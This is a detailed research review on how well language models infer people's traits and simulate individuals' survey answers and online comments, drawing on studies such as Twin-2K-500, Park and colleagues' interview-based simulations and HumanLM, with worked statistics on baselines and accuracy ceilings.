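Attribute inference is an older line of work. According to Lermen and colleagues, Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer location, occupation and income from people's online writing with high accuracy. The models used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but cost much less than an investigator. In 2025, Du and colleagues reported 85–92% accuracy for AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating model agents that extracts personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts.

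Those percentages are hard to interpret without a population baseline, which differs between attributes. A score of 85% would be far more impressive for occupation than for gender, since there are many occupations to choose from. It also matters whether the writer stated the fact. If someone complains about the parking at the hospital where she works as a nurse, a model can report her occupation by reading carefully, without inferring much about her.

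The 2026 matching results give some indirect evidence that model-written profiles are fairly accurate. In another of their tests, Lermen and colleagues had a model summarise each person's Hacker News activity, removed the direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent found the right person for 226 of 338 users and the wrong one for 25. A profile with the wrong city and profession would rarely lead to the right person. But the test didn't score each attribute separately, and one unusual fact can identify somebody even if the rest of the profile is poor.

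### Personality traits

Personality is harder to infer from text than a job title. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could infer it for 125 Facebook users who had shared their posts and taken a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire scored the *Big Five* traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from 1 to 5. Each user had at least 25 posts, totalling 867 words on average. GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) read each user's posts and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that person. The researchers then compared the resulting trait scores with the user's own.

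When asked the questions one at a time, GPT-4 gave openness scores that were off by 0.50 points on average. This was no better than Gemma and Llama, which were off by 0.47 when they answered the questionnaire about themselves without reading any posts.

This can happen because most people score fairly close to the average. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, guessing the average for everyone gives a mean error of about 0.80σ. The standard deviation for openness in this sample was 0.62, so the expected error is about 0.49, almost exactly the models' error. The study's main baseline instead draws a random score from the general population for each user. Under the same assumption, a random draw has an expected error of about 1.13σ, or 0.70, and the baseline's actual error was 0.68. A model can therefore easily beat this baseline without using any information about individual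 users. Di Cursi and colleagues also report constant guesses for comparison and state that a low average error is not evidence of personalisation.

GPT-4's estimates of openness were least accurate for the users whose real scores were lowest. Its average error was about 0.2 points for the highest-scoring quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. The median user scored 4.25, so a model that rates everyone as open-minded will look accurate overall, even though it is wrong about the users who aren't. Across the other traits and models, predictions for people with unusually low or high scores also tended to be too close to the middle, or to be good at one end of the scale and poor at the other.

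This is a problem for an author who wants to simulate a distinctive regular commenter, and distinctive commenters are probably the ones most worth simulating. Disagreeable commenters are a partial exception. Agreeableness was the trait GPT-4 inferred most convincingly, and reading the posts helped it most with the least agreeable quarter of users.

More text did not reliably help. When the researchers gave GPT-4 longer and longer portions of the six longest texts, its errors sometimes fell, sometimes stayed flat and sometimes rose. On the longest text, the open models' errors varied more, and Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond roughly 3,500 words. Six texts are not many, and two hundred comments could easily be longer than any of them, so these results don't show that pasting in more comments is pointless.

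A conversation designed to bring out someone's personality may work better than old posts. In a 2024 study by Peters and colleagues, cited in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 interviewed people and then estimated their traits. The estimates correlated with scores on standard questionnaires at up to 0.443, so even the best accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people.

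GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer proprietary models might do better. That is plausible, because models have rapidly improved at identifying who wrote a text. But a few hundred words of Facebook posts may not contain much information about how neurotic someone is, in which case a stronger model would soon hit a limit.

### From recognition to prediction

It is tempting to assume that a model which can pick out the regular's writing must also know what she would say next. There is something to this. By Bayes' rule,

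P(author | text) ∝ P(text | author) × P(author)

so a model that recognises her behaves as if it had some estimate of how likely she is to write a given text. A simulation needs an estimate of the same kind.

However, recognition only requires the text to be much likelier to come from her than from anyone else, and small cues add up quickly. Suppose a comment contains ten independent quirks of spelling, punctuation and topic, each twice as common in her writing as in other people's. Together they favour her by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, even if none of them is related to whether she agrees with the post. A model recognising her can also read her opinion in the finished comment, whereas a model predicting her reaction has to work out that opinion itself.

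Claude recognised Piper from a college essay she wrote as a teenager. Most people change their minds about a good deal in 15 years, so Claude may have recognised her by something other than her current opinions. The matching results also suggest that recognising a writer doesn't require knowing her opinions, since an old employer and a home town can identify somebody very well without revealing what she thinks of a new argument.

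Even correct information about a person's character may not be enough to simulate them. Di Cursi and colleagues ran a second test in which they gave the models each user's true Big Five scores instead of posts. Most of the models still failed to produce questionnaire answers that matched those scores for people at both ends of the scale. GPT-4 managed it convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism and less clearly for the other traits. This task was relatively easy, because the questionnaire measures the same traits that the models had been given. Predicting a person's view of a particular blog post from those five scores would be much harder.

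More description can even make predictions worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) compared personas giving only an age and a gender with detailed customer profiles in marketing and user-behaviour tasks. The simple personas predicted responses with 61.8% accuracy, against 52.7% for detailed profiles generated automatically and 50.7% for those written by experts. The personas described types of customer rather than real individuals, so the result doesn't show that a real person's history would do equally badly. It does suggest that an author who asks a chatbot for a detailed character sketch of the regular and predicts from it could be less accurate than with a much shorter description.

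## Simulations of survey respondents and interviewees

A model's predictions about a person are much easier to check in a survey than in a comment section, because everyone chooses from the same answers to the same questions and researchers can measure a retest ceiling by asking again. Two large projects have tested simulations of real Americans this way, one building them from interviews and the other from questionnaires. They produced the 85% and 88% figures mentioned earlier, but on new questions, a model with no information about the person did almost as well as the questionnaire-based simulations.

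### Two hours of interview

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to simulate 1,052 American adults. They have since redone the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and retitled the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Both versions simulate the same participants, whom the researchers interviewed and surveyed in the summer of 2024.

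Each participant first talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interview script, which sociologists had written for an earlier study, covered the person's life story, family, education and views on issues such as race and policing. After each answer, GPT-4o either asked a follow-up question or moved on. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and filled in a Big Five personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could use how closely people matched their own earlier answers as a ceiling for the simulations' accuracy.

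To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript and up to four survey questions into the model's prompt, and had the model answer as that person. They also tried replacing the transcript with basic demographics, a paragraph participants had written about themselves, or participants' answers to the rest of the survey. In another version, they combined those answers with the interview. The prompt never included the answer the model had to predict.

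An interview might still reveal some of the survey answers. Peng and colleagues raised this concern about the 2024 version because outsiders can't read the transcripts. For the current version, Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview.

### What the 85% means

The often-quoted 85% comes from the 2024 version. GPT-4o, given the interviews, matched 68.85% of participants' GSS answers, so it was wrong about nearly a third of them. Participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later, and dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives 85%.

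The current version also reports how often the sample's most common answer to each question is right, which makes the result easier to interpret. This population baseline is 59.3%, far above the 27% expected from random guessing. The table gives the current GSS accuracies, expressed in the two ways compared in the earlier worked example.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Share of the ceiling | Share of the possible gain |
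|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| People repeating themselves | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

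On this measure, an interview provides about half of what personal information could add, which is impressive for a model that has been given none of the person's survey answers. Demographics add almost nothing. A frontier model given a participant's age, gender, race and politics scored 76% of the ceiling, but that was only about one point better than always giving the most common answer.

The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model that the researchers trained on participants' answers. Its score suggests that the prompted simulations don't use everything in the transcripts. However, fine-tuning requires people's answers to the kind of question the model will be asked, and an author with an unpublished post has no reactions to train on.

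Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and ran the first analyses before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### What the interviews contributed

Park and colleagues describe two ways a model can get a survey answer from a transcript. The participant may have stated the answer while discussing something else, or the model may have to infer it. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. Opus 5.5 labelled the transcripts of 200 participants as stating the answer to about one question in ten and giving some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more.

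If guessing the most common answer is also right 59% of the time on questions whose answers were stated in the interviews, looking up those answers would add roughly 4 points (a tenth of the remaining 41%). The interviews added 10 points, so most of the gain probably came from inference.

A much shorter interview would have done nearly as well. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's way of speaking, gave 68.7%. The facts and opinions in the interview mattered much more than its style. This may explain why Facebook posts were so much less useful in the study by Di Cursi and colleagues, since people rarely post systematic accounts of their lives and views. However, that study also used older models and predicted only personality.

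The 2024 version reported that interviews were better than surveys as input, but in the current version they are tied. Both the model and the rule for what the prompt leaves out have changed. The 2024 prompt left out every answer in the same category as the question being asked. The current prompt leaves out only the answers to the GSS questions it asks, so the model can see how the person answered closely related ones. That probably helped the surveys catch up. Surveys did better on attitudes, while interviews did better on subjects such as work and religion.

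None of this information helped predict participants' choices in economic games, such as how much to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations that used the interview missed the person's real choice by an average of 0.28, the same error as guessing the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they played again. The researchers suggest that interviews may show what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

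### Five hundred survey answers

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built their twins entirely from questionnaires. They published the data, so other researchers have used it heavily. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves in early 2025, for an average of 2.4 hours per person. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included replications of classic experiments on biases in judgement. In a pricing study, participants also decided whether to buy each of 40 products.

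The researchers withheld the 88 questions from the experiments and the pricing study and gave each model the rest of the person's answers. The fourth wave repeated those 88 questions about two weeks after the third, and people's consistency with their earlier answers served as a ceiling. With partial credit for near misses, twins running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7%, about 87.7% of the 81.7% that people scored against their own earlier answers. Random guessing scored 59.2%.

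Changing the method made little difference. Toubia and colleagues tried about a dozen variants, including a larger model, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning on 500 participants, and all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. Replacing the full answers with a summary lowered the score by almost 4 points. As *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) points out, summarising the interviews in the other project hardly lowered the score, so how a summary organises information may matter as well as how much it keeps.

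Newer models haven't clearly raised the score either. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) ran the same 17 tasks on six other models, including Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and the most accurate model was DeepSeek V3-0324, which is older than those two.

### New questions for the same twins

In April to June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for the 19 "Funhouse Mirrors" studies and gave the same questions to their digital twins. 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The 164 outcomes included attitudes to hiring algorithms, knowledge of hidden fees and willingness to share a particular article on social media. Many of the questions were new, so the models could not have learned the usual answers to those from published papers.

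Twins with full data were only slightly more accurate than twins with demographics alone (0.748 against 0.746), and the difference was not statistically significant. The average individual-level correlation rose only from about 0.15 to 0.20, and the researchers note that 0.20 is about the correlation between height and intelligence.

A correlation can be turned into the chance of ranking two people correctly. If the real and predicted answers follow bell curves, a twin system with correlation *r* puts a random pair in the right order with probability

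1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

At *r* = 0.20, 56% of pairs would be ordered correctly, compared with 55% at *r* = 0.15. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographics would therefore correct the order of only about one or two pairs in a hundred.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The Twin-2K-500 and Funhouse Mirrors results look much more alike when both are compared with random guessing. The twins beat random guessing by 12.5 points on the original held-out questions and by 11.9 points on the new ones. Peng and colleagues showed that most of this advantage doesn't come from information about the individual, because the model with no information about anybody already beat random guessing by 10.5 points.

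The choice of baseline can't explain the interview results, because simulations given interviews scored 9 points higher than those given only demographics. Part of the difference comes from scoring, since the GSS results count only exact matches, whereas the Funhouse studies give partial credit, which raises the baseline. The type of correlation also matters. In the Big Five test, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 for simulations given only demographics. Yet those simulations missed people's trait scores by 0.65 points on average, the same error as guessing the sample average for everyone.

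The most important difference is probably how close the new questions were to the information in the prompt. The simulations in the interview study had a good deal of information about the topics on the GSS. The Funhouse twins had a long record of the person's personality and decision-making, but had to predict views on hidden fees. Zhang and Ma tested this more directly by varying the information they gave to twins answering a personality questionnaire. Twins given only the answers most relevant to personality did nearly as well as those given the full record, while twins given only demographics did much worse. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a method that carried over to unseen people and products within the Twin-2K-500 pricing task, but doesn't claim that it carries over to different kinds of question.

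Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, also found that giving the model a person's related answers helps. They used a locally run model to simulate how people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain would answer questions about personal finance. One set of simulations used seven demographic facts about each person, and the other added about 175 of that person's answers to a survey on health, work, money and family. The second set came closer to the real spread of answers, although it still had too few extreme ones.

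Peng and colleagues checked whether the problem lay in the personal records or in the language model. For each new question, they trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same records plus real participants' answers to that question. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the records apparently contained little that was relevant to the new questions. The digital twins, which had seen no answers to those questions, matched the correlation of a conventional model trained on about 180 people. So the language model used the available information fairly well, and a better model with the same records might not predict much more accurately.

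### Twins that vary less than people

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, the first of which is *insufficient individuation*, meaning that twins differ too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Full twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

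Low variation (*under-dispersion*) is a fault in a simulated population, but it isn't always a fault in a prediction about one person. Suppose the available information has correlation *r* with people's answers. The guess that minimises squared error is

guess = average + *r* × *z* × σ

where *z* is how unusual the person looks on that information and σ is the standard deviation of people's real answers. These guesses have a standard deviation of only *r*σ. With *r* = 0.2, the best guesses vary a fifth as much as people do. An author who wants the likeliest reaction of one reader should therefore expect something fairly close to the average, but eighty such predictions would make a very unrealistic comment section.

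Zhang and Ma spread out the twins' answers to match the distribution of human answers, but this consistently lowered the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real individuals. To predict individuals more accurately, a simulation needs better information about who differs from the average, and in which direction.

With the GSS, richer information did reduce the problem. Park and colleagues found that demographic simulations on Opus 5.5 had 70% of the variation in real answers, while those using interviews and surveys had 87%. When they repeated the comparison with a generic simulation for 200 participants, demographic simulations agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With interview and survey answers added, the simulations agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). The researchers did not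 run this test on the new questions from the Funhouse studies, where the same improvement might be harder to achieve.

### Stereotypes, biases and too much knowledge

The second distortion is *stereotyping*. The Funhouse twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to those of real people, with an average distance of 0.132 against 0.252. Even with hundreds of answers to draw on, the model still relied heavily on generalizations about people of that age, education and politics. Park and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations built from self-written paragraphs. These agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points, whereas simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person more often, by 3.6 points.

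*Representation bias* means that twins are more accurate for some groups than others. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Part of such a gap can arise because some groups answer less consistently when asked the same questions again. On the GSS, the accuracy gap between political groups was 7.9 points for simulations based on demographics and 5.2 points for those based on the most information about each person. The groups' own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points. Even so, an author with politically extreme readers should probably trust simulations of them less.

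Twins also showed *ideological biases*, though not all in one political direction. In the Funhouse studies, they trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more supportive of regulating hidden fees and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. The original Twin-2K-500 results include a more partisan example, in which about 45% of people supported increased deportations while 74% of the twins opposed them. The newer GSS simulations had almost no overall partisan lean, so the bias may depend on the model or the choice of questions.

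The last distortion, *hyper-rationality*, has proved the hardest to remove. In a Twin-2K-500 experiment on whether an irrelevant number affects people's estimates, 98.8% of twins gave the exact number of African countries in the United Nations. In another, participants could take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused it, but only 4% of twins did. Zhang and Ma found refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% in five other models. DeepSeek V4-Flash showed some sign of progress elsewhere, reproducing 11 of 16 human biases, while the others reproduced between 5 and 7.

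Information about the individual helps only a little here. Garzón and colleagues found that simulations gave too few wrong or "don't know" answers to questions about financial knowledge, and that adding a person's survey answers reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and surveys roughly halved most of the measured distortions but made no measurable difference to hyper-rationality in the economic games. Fine-tuning replaced the hyper-rationality with excessive generosity.

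### Can twins replace some of the people?

Researchers would save money if twins could fill in for missing participants, even imperfectly. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) define *statistical substitutability* as the extent to which twins' predictions can reduce the number of human answers needed for a valid estimate of, for example, an average or the effect of an experiment.

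The method they test doesn't treat twins as extra people. Researchers first compare twins with some real participants to correct the twins' average error. They then use predictions for additional people to make the estimate more precise. This second step works only if the twins predict which people will answer above or below the average for their experimental group. If the correlation between twins' and people's answers within those groups is ρ, the largest possible reduction in the estimate's variance is about ρ². A study that has recruited 90% of its planned participants could make up the rest only if

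ρ² > 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

which requires a correlation of at least 0.32.

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for 12 experimental comparisons in Twin-2K-500, using its published GPT-4.1-mini predictions. The median was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26, too low for the twins to make up a 10% shortfall in any comparison. One experiment tested whether people prefer a riskier choice when the options are described as losses instead of gains. The twins showed an effect of about the right size, 0.94 standard deviations against 0.76 for people, but the correlation was 0.003, so they didn't predict who would respond more strongly to the wording.

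These experiments are a hard test because a personality questionnaire may contain very little information about who falls for a particular trick of wording. The researchers therefore also tried a survey about how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where knowing a person's party should help. GPT-5.4 reached an average correlation of 0.22 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.19, while Qwen3.8-27B did slightly worse than Qwen3.5-27B. Newer models reproduced the average results better in all three model families tested, but even the best could have reduced the number of human participants needed by only a small share.

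Zhang and Ma tested whether twins' answers mean the same thing psychologically as people's. Each item on a good personality questionnaire reflects an underlying trait to some degree. For scores to be comparable, the items should reflect the traits about equally strongly in people and twins, a condition called *metric invariance*. None of the comparisons met it. More than half of the items differed in how strongly they reflected the trait, often reflecting it more strongly in twins. So a twin that gives one extraverted answer is likely to give others more consistently than a person would.

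The answers in the GSS simulations were also too consistent with each other. The average correlation between answers to pairs of questions was 0.12 for real participants, 0.36 for demographic simulations and 0.21 for those using interviews and surveys. People hold many opinions that don't fit their general outlook, and a simulation that leaves out such inconsistencies will miss some of the most surprising things a reader might say.

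### From survey answers to a reaction

These results are somewhat encouraging for the author with the draft, because the regular's past comments are often much closer to the new post than the Funhouse twins' records were to their new questions. If she has argued about the same subject before, the chatbot may only need to find and apply an opinion she has already expressed. They are less encouraging for a post on a subject she has never discussed. Both large projects collected their data specifically to build twins, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out, while her comments cover only the subjects she found worth arguing about.

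The survey questions most like a reaction to a post are among the harder ones to simulate. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions, on positive or negative evaluations, and on questions where people might want to give a socially acceptable answer. A comment on a contentious post can easily involve all three. Reactions may also depend on recent events, and twins may not account for them properly. When Zhang and Ma simulated answers to a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic, telling three of their four models the date and what was happening at the time changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less.

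A survey also removes some of the choices that a reader makes. Researchers give her a question and a list of answers, and pay her to choose one. On a blog, she first decides whether to respond and to which part of the post. A twin could correctly predict that she would rate her agreement at 3 out of 7 but fail to predict that her whole comment would be about a footnote. Willingness to share an article, one of the Funhouse outcomes, is closer to online behaviour, but it is still what people say they would do, and the economic games suggest that accuracy about stated attitudes may not carry over to actions.

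It is also harder to know how good a prediction of a comment could be, because there is no easy way to measure a retest ceiling. If the author asked the regular for a second comment on the same post, she would already have read it and would probably remember her first comment.

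## Predicting real comments from a person's past comments

Comment archives allow a test much closer to what the author with the draft wants to do. Researchers pick someone who has commented many times, hide one of their comments, and give a model the post it answered along with the person's earlier comments. The model predicts the hidden comment, and the researchers compare the two. The test doesn't measure whether the person would have commented at all, and researchers usually score the predictions automatically instead of asking people who know the commenter. So far, models have been much better at predicting the kind of reply a post attracts than what distinguishes one commenter from another.

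### What past comments add

Schwager and colleagues call this task *Conditioned Comment Prediction*. In February 2026 they reported results for three open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral), each with about 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They kept only direct replies to a post or article, dropped any that contained links or images, and hid each person's latest remaining reply for the model to predict. They gave the model 3 to 29 of the person's earlier exchanges, formatted as a chat in which the model had written the person's replies.

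The table shows how Llama 3.1 did on the 650 English test users. Distance is the embedding distance between predicted and real replies, so lower is better. Length is the length of the predicted replies relative to the real ones.

| Information about the person | Distance, unmodified model | Length | Distance, fine-tuned model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 4.4 | 0.418 | 1.0 |
| Profile | 0.513 | 4.9 | 0.407 | 0.9 |
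| Past comments | 0.428 | 1.1 | 0.399 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.420 | 1.1 | 0.397 | 1.0 |

Past comments reduced the unmodified model's distance from 0.615 to 0.428. A large part of that improvement probably came from seeing what a reply on X looks like, which the model could have learned from anybody's comments. Without past comments, its replies were more than four times too long, and it needed only about five examples before its replies stabilized.

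After fine-tuning on 3,800 other users, the model scored 0.418 with no information about the test person, slightly better than the unmodified model did with the person's own comments. Adding up to 29 of those comments and a profile improved the fine-tuned model's score by only 0.021, about a tenth of the 0.197 gained from fine-tuning alone. This small improvement is probably real, since the score with both kinds of information varied by only about 0.001 between runs.

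Giving the unmodified model a different user's comments would have been a useful test. If those helped almost as much as the user's own, the model would mostly be learning the format. Schwager and colleagues suggest that generic examples could keep replies to the right length, but they didn't include such examples in their comparison.

One of their English examples shows how good a prediction can look. A post complained that Skittles had gone "completely woke" by featuring a drag queen. The real user replied, "Never really liked Skittles. Now I know why. Pathetic". The unmodified model insulted the person who posted the complaint, apparently taking the wrong side. The fine-tuned model wrote "Now I know why I never liked them", and the distance fell from 0.27 to 0.08.

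This is almost the same comment, but plenty of people who agreed with the post might have written it. The published examples don't include the users' histories, so readers can't tell whether the model took the joke from this person's earlier comments or from training on thousands of similar replies. This example is also one of a few the researchers chose to show, and in another the fine-tuned model did much worse than the unmodified one.

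### English and Luxembourgish

In English, fine-tuning helped all three models. When Llama 3.1 had both a profile and past comments, fine-tuning lowered its distance from 0.420 to 0.397 and raised its BLEU score, which measures word overlap, from 0.053 to 0.083.

In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning made predictions look more realistic but moved them further from what people had said. The distance between Llama 3.1's predictions and the real comments rose from 0.579 to 0.605. Fine-tuning cut Ministral's replies from about three times too long to nearly the right length, but their distance still rose from 0.583 to 0.597. German results fell in between, with better wording and almost no change in distance.

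Schwager and colleagues suspect that small models know too little Luxembourgish to learn more than a comment's surface features. That is plausible, but the Luxembourgish comments, which responded to news articles on a moderated site, may also have been harder to predict than replies on X. It is unclear how much a bigger model would help. Going from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family improved the fine-tuned English score only from 0.420 to 0.408, but current frontier models are far larger.

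### Comments or a profile

An author could paste in the regular's comments or a chatbot's summary of her. In this study the comments worked clearly better for an unmodified model (0.428 against 0.513). A profile can describe someone as a blunt conservative but leave out that she writes one line at a time. The profile in this study covered demographics, use of language, worldview and behaviour, but Llama 3.1 still wrote replies almost five times too long.

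After fine-tuning, the choice between a profile and past comments mattered much less. The profile alone gave about half of the small improvement from personal information (0.011 of 0.021), while past comments alone gave nearly all of it (0.019). A profile is therefore hardly worth writing if the comments are available and fit in the prompt. The fine-tuned model's word overlap was still rising at 29 past comments, so if a person has written two hundred, the prompt should probably include more than 29.

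### Rewarding agreement with the real comment

Wu and colleagues argue that copying people's wording is the wrong goal. In March 2026 they released HumanLM, a method for training a simulator to work out what lies behind a comment, and Humanual, a benchmark for testing it. Humanual contains about 216,000 responses from 26,000 people. The responses include YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit comments on personal dilemmas, replies to political posts on Medium, business emails and messages to chatbots.

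HumanLM starts from six kinds of *latent state*, which are things about the writer that shape a comment but may not appear in it. In the imagined examples here, the regular commenter replies to a post in favour of a city congestion charge.

| State | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | People only change their habits when it costs them money |
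| Goal | What she wants the comment to achieve | To get the author to correct a figure |
| Value | What she thinks should matter | Poor drivers shouldn't pay the most |
| Stance | Her agreement with a particular claim | Somewhat opposes the charge |
| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild irritation at the author's confidence |
| Communication | How she puts her message together | Starts with a question, then gives evidence |

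During training, the model, based on Qwen3-8B, receives a profile of a real person and a post they answered. In some training steps it writes several guesses at one of the person's states, such as four guesses at their stance. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, compares each guess with the real comment and scores it from 0 to 1. The training algorithm then makes guesses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In other steps the model writes whole comments, and the judge scores them in the same way.

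To score a comment, the judge picks out one to three key points in the real one and rates how well the prediction matches each. It averages these ratings to get the coverage *C*, and sets a penalty *P* for anything irrelevant or contradictory that the model added. The score is

max(0, min(1, *C* − *P*))

Suppose the regular commenter questions a statistic, half-accepts the conclusion and asks for a source. A prediction scores 1 for including the doubt about the statistic, 0.5 for being vague about the conclusion and 0 for omitting the request for a source, so its coverage is the average, 0.5. If it also includes a made-up anecdote about her commute, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the final score to 0.3.

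Scoring each state separately avoids the ambiguity of a single score for a whole comment. A prediction with the right stance and the wrong emotion might get 0.3, as might one with the reverse, so the score doesn't show which part the model should change. A score for stance alone gives much clearer feedback. After training, the model reasons about the states before writing a comment.

HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 across the six datasets, compared with 9.5 for Qwen3-8B without the training. Training with rewards only for whole comments gave 10.3, or 10.4 when the model also reasoned first, so most of the improvement came from adding the states. Fine-tuning the model to copy real comments gave the lowest score, 6.5.

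These scores are low partly because the judge is strict. Its instructions reserve scores above 0.8 for outstanding matches, and it subtracts points for reasonable guesses that the real person didn't mention. The models' ranking is more informative than their absolute scores, and there are two reasons to take it fairly seriously. The final test used a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, so HumanLM couldn't win merely by fitting the judge used in its training. HumanLM's comments also had embeddings more similar to those of the real comments (an average of 45.7 out of 100, against 42.5 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning), even though training never rewarded this similarity.

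Results varied a lot between datasets. HumanLM scored 25.6 on the Reddit dilemmas but 9.6 on news comments and 6.1 on messages to chatbots. Replies to dilemmas may be easier to predict because nearly all of them do one of a few things, such as blaming the poster or offering advice, while a comment on a news video can be about almost anything.

### The live study

The researchers also tested HumanLM on 111 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants answered questions about their values and how they handle conflict, then read a Reddit dilemma and wrote a reply of at least 40 words. They then saw three simulated versions of their reply, one each from HumanLM, Qwen3-8B with reasoning, and the model trained on whole-comment rewards with reasoning.

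HumanLM's version was the most similar for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for Qwen3-8B and 27.9% for the other model. HumanLM's advantage over both was statistically significant but modest, since three equally good systems would each win about a third of the time.

Wu and colleagues report that 55.9% of people found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own in the introduction, but 68.6% in the results section. The lower figure is probably right, because it equals 62 of the 111 people. No whole number of people out of 111 gives 68.6%, while the study's other percentages all correspond to whole numbers. The introduction gives 45.0% for the best alternative to HumanLM.

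Even 55.9% sounds much more impressive than 13.2 out of 100, but participants had no reply from another real person to compare with. Reddit dilemmas often have a popular answer. In one of the study's posts, two women hide their stepsister's passport so she has to stay home and babysit, and most readers will presumably object. A reply that objects will seem similar to what many people would write, regardless of what the model knows about them. To find out how much the personal information helped, researchers would also need to show participants a simulation of somebody else.

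The live study also used questionnaires instead of past comments. It therefore supports the claim that HumanLM can produce a reply people recognise as close to their own, but it provides little evidence about how much pasting in the regular's comment history would help the author.

### Why copying real comments helped in one study and hurt in another

Fine-tuning on real comments improved English predictions for Schwager and colleagues but gave the worst results for Wu and colleagues, probably in large part because they measured different things. Schwager and colleagues used word overlap and embedding distance, which give better scores to replies with the right length, subject and vocabulary, all of which a model can learn by copying. Wu and colleagues used a judge that scores replies mainly on whether they express the same opinion and main points as the real comment, rather than on wording.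 On the Reddit dilemmas, the fine-tuned model scored 22.7 for stance, against 38.8 for the unmodified model and 49.9 for HumanLM.

Ordinary fine-tuning treats every word of a comment as equally important. If a commenter writes "Sorry, but I don't buy this at all", only a couple of the words show that she disagrees. A model can predict most of the sentence correctly and still predict the opposite opinion.

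Copying also produces a different kind of guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regular objects to 70% of posts like the draft. A perfect imitation of her would also object 70% of the time, so its stance would match hers in

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of cases. A model that always objected would match her 70% of the time. Training on the judge's scores pushes a model towards the single safest answer, while training on real comments pushes it to reproduce the whole range. The safest answer is better if the author wants one best guess, and the full range is better if the author wants to know what might happen.

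The studies also gave their models different information. The prompt for Schwager and colleagues' fine-tuned model included the person's recent replies as a guide to length and tone. The models on Humanual had a profile summarised from up to 20 early comments. The fine-tuned model on Humanual also tended to write too much, and the judge deducts points for that.

Fine-tuning on comments doesn't always make a simulator worse at simulating opinions. On Humanual's chatbot conversations, the fine-tuned model averaged 9.9 on the six states and the unmodified one 7.6. In *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the fine-tuning on the smaller Qwen3-4B and tested it on the political comments with a different judge. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the unmodified one (3.2 against 2.4 out of 100), though a model trained on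 rewards for whole comments scored 5.3.

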